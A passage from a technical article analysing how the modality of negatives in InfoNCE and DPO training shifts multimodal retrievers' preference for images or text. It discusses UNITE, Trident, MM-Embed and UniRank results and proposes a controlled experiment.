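Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Curation*, apply the same rule to a retriever called UNITE. For each query, their loss sets the score of every candidate whose modality differs from the positive's to minus infinity, which removes it from the InfoNCE sum. Suppose a batch has four queries, whose positives are a passage, a photograph, another passage and a video. The first query then has only the other passage as a negative, instead of all three other items. They adopted the rule because they suspected that comparisons across modalities add noise to training, and were not trying to prevent a modality preference.

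Some DPO methods already use matched pairs. MISP-DPO, for example, ranks the right image above several wrong images. For response pairs, the developer has to make sure that both answers follow the same modality. In the sky example, the prompt could contain one photograph of the right day and one of a different day, so that "blue" and "grey" both come from photographs.

The last step matters because the model can use any other difference that remains. Suppose 60% of the chosen passages but only 20% of the rejected ones have more than 100 words. Length alone would then identify the chosen passage with 70% accuracy, by Curci and colleagues' formula. A classifier that sees only the items can find less obvious cues, as it can for damaged images, but the developer should run it on each modality separately.

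Reusing items removes many of these cues. For example, the passage about the bridge can serve as the rejected answer to a question about the railway station. If each item appears once as chosen and once as rejected, nothing about the item alone predicts rejection. S-VCO's symmetric loss uses the same principle. However, a reused item is often too obviously wrong to be a hard negative.

### Hard negatives that may be right

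Easy negatives waste much of the training. *DA-DPO* (2026) divided held-out multimodal pairs by estimated difficulty and found that ordinary DPO over-optimised the easy pairs and fitted the hard ones poorly. The hard pairs usually require attention to fine detail. But harder negatives are also more likely to be correct answers that nobody labelled as correct.

This problem is especially common in recommendation. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a shopper's next item from earlier ones, using product images and descriptions. The shopper's actual next item is the positive. Any other item can be a negative, even one the shopper might have liked but never saw.

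One experiment compared three ways of choosing the negative for DPO on Amazon's toys and games data, using NDCG@5, which gives more credit the closer the right item is to the top of the first five results. The model scored 0.0495 without DPO. It scored 0.0491 with random negatives, 0.0497 when the negative was always its highest-scoring wrong item, and 0.0521 when the negative was sampled at random from its 50 highest-scoring wrong items. Neither the random negatives nor the hardest ones made much difference.

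Huang and colleagues argue that sampling keeps the negatives hard without repeatedly penalising the same unlabelled positive. A pool of 50 worked better than pools of 10, 20 or 100. The gain is about 5%, and the best pool size probably depends on how complete the labels are. Every product had both an image and a description, so the experiment supports the advice to use hard negatives but does not test whether to choose them from the matching modality.

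In the bridge case, matching could make false negatives more common, because a search for similar photographs will often find the same bridge from another angle. The developer could apply the test that Chang and colleagues used for their reranker and discard any candidate that leads a model to the right answer.

### Matched pairs in the two-weight model

With matched pairs, the modality difference $d$ is 0 every time. The margin $M = ac + bd$ reduces to $ac$, and the push on the modality weight is

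$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \sigma(-M)\,d = 0$$

The pair does not change $b$, however badly the model ranks it. In the bridge case, $b$ would stay at 0 while the content weight $a$ settled at 1.39.

The resulting model would order 80% of pairs correctly, both in training and on mixed pairs after deployment. A developer who compared only training accuracy would still prefer the one-sided data, which gave 90% in training.

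Matching also works when the positives are unevenly split between modalities. If 90% of the chosen items were passages, $d$ would still be 0 in every pair, but the model would have few photographs from which to learn what makes a photograph relevant.

In a real network, training on matched pairs may still shift the modality preference slightly, because the same parameters process both modalities, as MAPLE's results suggest. But nothing about matched pairs should consistently move the preference in one direction.

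### Why an existing preference survives

The cancellation that prevents a new preference also protects an old one. To see this for DPO, split the model's log-probability for a candidate $c$ into three parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) = f_\theta(c, x) + k_\theta(t, x) - \log Z_\theta(x)$$

where:

- $f_\theta$ is the part that depends on the candidate's content;
- $k_\theta$ is an offset that every candidate of modality $t$ receives for question $x$;
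- $Z_\theta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the chosen candidate $c_w$ and the rejected candidate $c_l$ share a modality, they have the same $k_\theta$ and the same $Z_\theta$. The same is true in the reference model, so the reward margin is

$$M = \beta\big[f_\theta(c_w, x) - f_\theta(c_l, x)\big] - \beta\big[f_{\text{ref}}(c_w, x) - f_{\text{ref}}(c_l, x)\big]$$

The offset no longer appears in the loss, so the loss is the same whether the model adds nothing to each photograph's score or adds ten points. The gradient of the loss with respect to the offset is therefore zero and provides no signal to correct it.

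Suppose that before DPO the model gives relevant items 0.5 points more than irrelevant ones (the content weight), and gives every photograph a bonus of 2. With β at 1, training on matched pairs raises the content weight by 1.39. The passage with the bridge's opening year then scores 1.89, still below the photograph of the wrong bridge, which scores 2. If the bonus had been 1.5, the passage would have moved ahead. A higher content weight can therefore outweigh a moderate bias towards photographs without changing it.

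UNITE's loss has the same limitation, because it compares candidates only within a modality. This is harmless for many uses. If a user searches a video-only collection, every candidate receives the same offset, so the ranking does not change.

### What balanced negatives correct

Modality-balanced negatives produce mixed pairs in both directions, which can correct a modality preference. Suppose a model has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and the content difference is 1 in every mixed pair. In half the pairs, a photograph is chosen over a passage, and the other half are reversed.

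When the photograph is the right choice, the margin is 1.5 and the pair's weight is 0.18. When the passage is the right choice, the margin is only 0.5 and the weight is 0.38. The average push on $b$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.18) - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.38) \approx -0.10$$

so training reduces the preference for photographs. With $b$ at 2, the push would be −0.34. The correction is stronger for a larger bias and disappears when $b$ reaches 0.

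With InfoNCE, this correction also reduces a bias that existed before training. In DPO, however, $b$ measures only the change since training began, so balanced pairs leave the earlier bias unchanged.

One can avoid this by dropping the reference terms, as MAPLE does, or by using more mixed pairs that favour the passage than pairs that favour the photograph. To cancel a photograph bonus of 2 with β at 1, $b$ must settle at −2, which requires about 7.4 mixed pairs that favour the passage for every one that favours the photograph.

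The ratio is much smaller at the usual β of 0.1, because the loss multiplies every change in log-probability by β. A split of 55 to 45 would then cancel the same bonus if training ran until the weights settled. Real training usually stops well before that, but by the same calculation an accidental split of 55 to 45 could eventually shift the odds between a photograph and a passage by a factor of seven.

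Equal totals can still push $b$ in one direction, for two reasons:

- The negatives may differ in difficulty. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, and the content difference is 0.5 in pairs with text negatives but 2 in pairs with image negatives. The average push on $b$ is then +0.13, towards photographs.
- The positives may be unequal. If 90% of the chosen items are passages and the negatives are half text and half images, passages beat photographs in 45% of all pairs and lose to them in 5%. $b$ would settle at −2.20, a strong preference for text.

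The developer should therefore balance the two kinds of mixed pair, not just the totals. The table summarises the effects that the two-weight model predicts with this balance.

| Negatives | New preference | Existing preference |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Against the negatives' modality | Grows or shrinks, depending on its direction |
| Matched | None | Stays the same |
| Balanced, with DPO | None | Stays the same |
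| Balanced, without a reference model | None | Shrinks |

### Putting all modalities in one softmax

Sun and colleagues designed a retrieval method, Trident, to address the limit of within-modality comparisons. They prove that offsets also cancel when each modality has its own softmax. The model can then rank passages and images well separately without its scores being comparable across the two. Balanced training data does not remove this problem if the comparisons stay within each modality.

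Trident starts with an image of a document, such as a slide or a page with a chart. Another model writes a detailed description of the image and a short summary. Each query then has three positives: the description, the image, and the image with the summary. The other documents in the batch serve as negatives, also in all three forms. The loss compares everything in one softmax:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{3} \sum_{p} \log \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

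where $p$ runs over the three positives and $j$ over the positives and all the negatives.

Sun and colleagues show that this loss does respond to an offset. If $k_t$ is an amount added to every score in modality $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k_t} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(P_t - \frac{1}{3}\right)$$

where $P_t$ is the share of the softmax probability that goes to candidates of that modality. If text receives 70% of the probability, the gradient is positive and training lowers the scores of text in general. If images receive 10%, training raises theirs.

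They trained two models on 41,000 document questions. The table gives NDCG@10, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six benchmarks. The spread is the standard deviation of average similarity across the six possible pairings of text, images and combined documents, so a lower spread means modality affects similarity less.

| Model | Images only | Mixed collection | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.59 | 40.12 | 0.055 |
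| Qwen3-VL-2B, balanced positives only | 77.36 | 66.36 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, full Trident | 80.51 | 73.90 | 0.004 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 | 51.42 | 42.68 | – |
| Jina-CLIP-v2, balanced positives only | 52.78 | 55.11 | – |
| Jina-CLIP-v2, full Trident | 53.04 | 55.51 | – |

The spread of 0.055 comes from a finished embedding model, while the two trained versions started from Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a general model. The fall to 0.009 is therefore not a before-and-after result, and part of the difference could come from the embedding model's own training.

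The Jina results allow a fairer comparison because all three rows start from the same model. Balanced positives raised that model's score by 12.4 points on the mixed collection but by only 1.4 on images alone, so most of the gain must have come from better comparison across modalities. Some of it may also reflect familiarity with the text descriptions, because one model wrote them for both training and testing.

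The shared softmax added 7.5 points for Qwen but only 0.4 for Jina. On collections of natural images, it added about 2.8 points for each model. These gains are reasonable evidence that the joint loss helps. The comparison does not directly test matched negatives, because neither version was designed to compare candidates only within their own modality.

Trident also reduced the rate of the mistake in the bridge case. For Jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small, another recent retriever, a hard text negative outscored the relevant document for 53.2% of queries when that document was an image, and for 12.8% when it was text. For the Qwen version of Trident, the rates were 11.8% and 10.4%.

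Sun and colleagues then tried to make the three forms of each document equally similar to the query. This reduced the spread only from 0.004 to 0.003 and made retrieval slightly worse. They suggest that the forms should not always score the same, because an image may contain evidence that its description leaves out.

A DPO loss with several negatives could place candidates from all modalities in one softmax in the same way, but removing an existing preference would require dropping the reference terms.

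### When the user asks for a modality

Choosing negatives from the matching modality is wrong when the task specifies a modality. If a user asks for a photograph of a bridge, even an excellent passage about it is a wrong result, and the model must be trained with passages as negatives to learn this.

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Embed*, trained retrievers for tasks of this kind. Each query comes with an instruction such as a request for an image that matches a caption. They first trained a retriever with random negatives from the batch, then used it to find the top 50 candidates for each query and took two kinds of hard negative from them:

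- candidates of the wrong modality that ranked above the labelled positive;
- candidates of the requested modality that ranked below position 45.

The cut-off at 45 reduces the risk of using an unlabelled positive as a negative. During training, each query receives one hard negative, equally likely to be of either kind.

The largest change was in a version of LLaVA-NeXT whose language model came from NV-Embed-v1, a text retriever. After training with random negatives, it ranked an image first for only 42.1% of requests for images from MSCOCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. With the new negatives, it did so for 100% of them, and the share for which it ranked the right image first rose from 14.1% to 49.8%.

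Lin and colleagues changed both the difficulty and the modality of the negatives, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. The wrong-modality negatives are the more likely explanation for the rise to 100%, because hard negatives of the requested modality cannot correct an offset between modalities. That offset cancels when the positive and negative samples share a modality.

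In the two-weight model, the useful feature here is whether an item has the modality the user requested. To teach this, the training data needs both requests for text paired with image negatives and requests for images paired with text negatives. If the data contained only requests for images, a general bonus for images would lower the loss just as well.

*MM-Embed* also provides evidence that one-sided negatives are not the only source of modality preferences. Text made up 42.6% of the positives in the training data, images 27.4% and combined items 29.9%. Random negatives come from other queries' positives, so text was also the most common negative, yet the retrievers favoured text. Lin and colleagues conclude that random sampling did not cause the preference.

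That conclusion is sound, but it does not contradict the gradient argument. When positives and negatives come from the same mixture, an image is the positive and a passage the negative as often as the reverse, so by that argument training should push the model little towards either modality. The preference more likely came from the starting model. LLaVA-NeXT with its original language model returned an image first in 91.0% of cases when prompted to summarise each input in one word.

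After training with the new negatives, the version with the text retriever scored slightly lower on a separate set of text searches, down from 51.6 to 49.7. Lin and colleagues suggest that the training caused this by reducing the model's bias towards text. But those collections contain only text, so a lower offset for text would reduce every score equally and cannot explain the drop. The version with the original language model improved on the same searches, from 40.8 to 46.4.

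### Choosing negatives by score alone

A developer who simply takes the highest-scoring wrong candidates as negatives may get a lopsided mixture of modalities without noticing. Yang and colleagues choose negatives this way for UniRank's preference pairs. After supervised fine-tuning, their reranker scores the candidates for each question. In the scientific literature task, where the candidates are paragraphs, figures and tables, every irrelevant candidate in the top 30 becomes a hard negative. For design patents, the cut-off is the top five.

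UniRank has no quota for either modality, and Yang and colleagues do not report how many hard negatives were text and how many were images. The mixture may have been balanced by chance, so a modality preference is a risk but has not been shown. If the reranker overrated figures after fine-tuning, figures would make up most of the hard negatives, for which "no" is the chosen response.

Suppose "no" is right for 80% of the figures in the pairs and for 50% of the paragraphs. A model that used only modality would give "yes" log-odds 1.39 lower for figures than for paragraphs. Each of these pairs contains only one candidate, so matching means keeping the shares of "yes" and "no" the same in each modality.

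A lopsided mixture of negatives can help at first if it counteracts the model's existing bias, as it may have done for Liu and colleagues' UniVL-DR. But Yang and colleagues collect the hard negatives once, before preference training, so the same pairs would keep shifting the model in the same direction after the original bias had gone. Huang and colleagues instead update their pool as the model trains.

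The benefit of hard negatives in UniRank is also uncertain. Replacing them with random ones lowered the share of questions with a relevant candidate ranked first from 60.0% to 51.1% for scientific papers, and from 65.2% to 63.6% for patents. Yang and colleagues list 386 scientific test questions, but almost all their recall figures for that task are multiples of 1/45. If they used about 45 questions, the nine-point drop for scientific papers is a difference of only four questions.

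A simple safeguard would be to take the top 15 paragraphs and the top 15 figures or tables instead of the top 30 overall. The developer could then adjust those two counts so that each modality has the same share of positives.

### Matching, balancing or combining

If the model will only compare items of one modality, matched negatives are enough. They make the model learn about content, and any remaining offset does not affect its rankings.

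For a mixed collection, it is safer to combine matched pairs, which train the model to judge content within each modality, with mixed pairs in both directions, which keep the scores comparable across modalities. When the positives are half text and half images, drawing balanced negatives at random produces this combination, because half the pairs are matched. When the positives are unevenly split, the developer has to choose the mixed pairs deliberately.

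The developer should also measure the model's modality preference before training. If the model already favours one modality, neither matched nor balanced pairs will remove that preference under ordinary DPO. The developer would need either a loss without a reference model or enough extra pairs favouring the other modality to offset the measured bias. Adding pairs is risky if the bias differs between types of question, because a correction that suits questions about dates could be too strong for questions about colours.

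Based on their own DPO test, Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that an objective may have to account for modality preferences in both directions to improve balance consistently across both input orders.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No published DPO experiment appears to compare one-sided, matched and balanced negatives while keeping everything else the same. OmniDPO's comparison of noisy video with noisy audio comes closest, but it uses input pairs. A direct test could use the bridge case.

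Each prompt would contain a question about an invented bridge and two passages, one about that bridge and one about another with a similar name. The model can't answer from memory because the bridges are invented, and the similar names make the passages hard enough to tell apart that the model is more likely to rely on a shortcut. The chosen response would give the date from the right passage, and the rejected response would give the date from the wrong one.

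Every passage would exist as text and as an image of the same text. The right passage would be text in half the prompts and an image in the other half, and it would come first as often as second. Only the form of the wrong passage would differ between the training sets:

| Training set | Form of the wrong passage | Predicted effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text negatives | Always text | Shift towards images |
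| Image negatives | Always an image | Shift towards text |
| Matched | Same as the right passage | No shift |
| Balanced | Text or image equally often, whatever the form of the right passage | No shift |

The experimenter would also run supervised fine-tuning on each set, using only the right answers. With text negatives, for example, the right answer follows the image in every prompt that mixes images and text, so a model could learn to favour images even without seeing any rejected answers. The difference between DPO and fine-tuning would show how much the rejected answers add to this kind of preference.

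The test should present each new question in four ways. The right passage would appear as text or as an image, in first or second place, and the wrong passage would take the other form and place. A model that judges content would be right all four times. A model that always follows images would be right only in the two presentations where the right passage is an image, and a model that always follows the last passage would be right only in the two where the right passage comes second. The experimenter could then separate a modality preference from an order effect and report the image-over-text gap for each order.

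Three further checks would rule out other explanations:

- Testing each passage alone, in both forms, would show whether the model simply misreads the images.
- Testing two passages of the same form would show whether it has learned to judge content within each modality.
- Repeating the experiment with photographs and written descriptions would show whether the result extends beyond images of text.

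With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of a percentage would be at most 1.6 points for each presentation. Several training runs per set would show how much the results vary by chance.

If text negatives and image negatives shifted the same starting model's modality preference in opposite directions, and did so more strongly under DPO than under fine-tuning, the modality of the negatives would clearly be the cause. But if both shifted the preference in the same direction, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps how well the model processes images.

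The experiment should include a model that already has a strong modality preference, such as LLaVA-v1.6-34B, which favoured text in both orders in Lee and colleagues' tests. Training it on the balanced set with and without the reference terms would test the prediction that ordinary DPO leaves its preference for text largely unchanged, while the version without a reference model reduces it.
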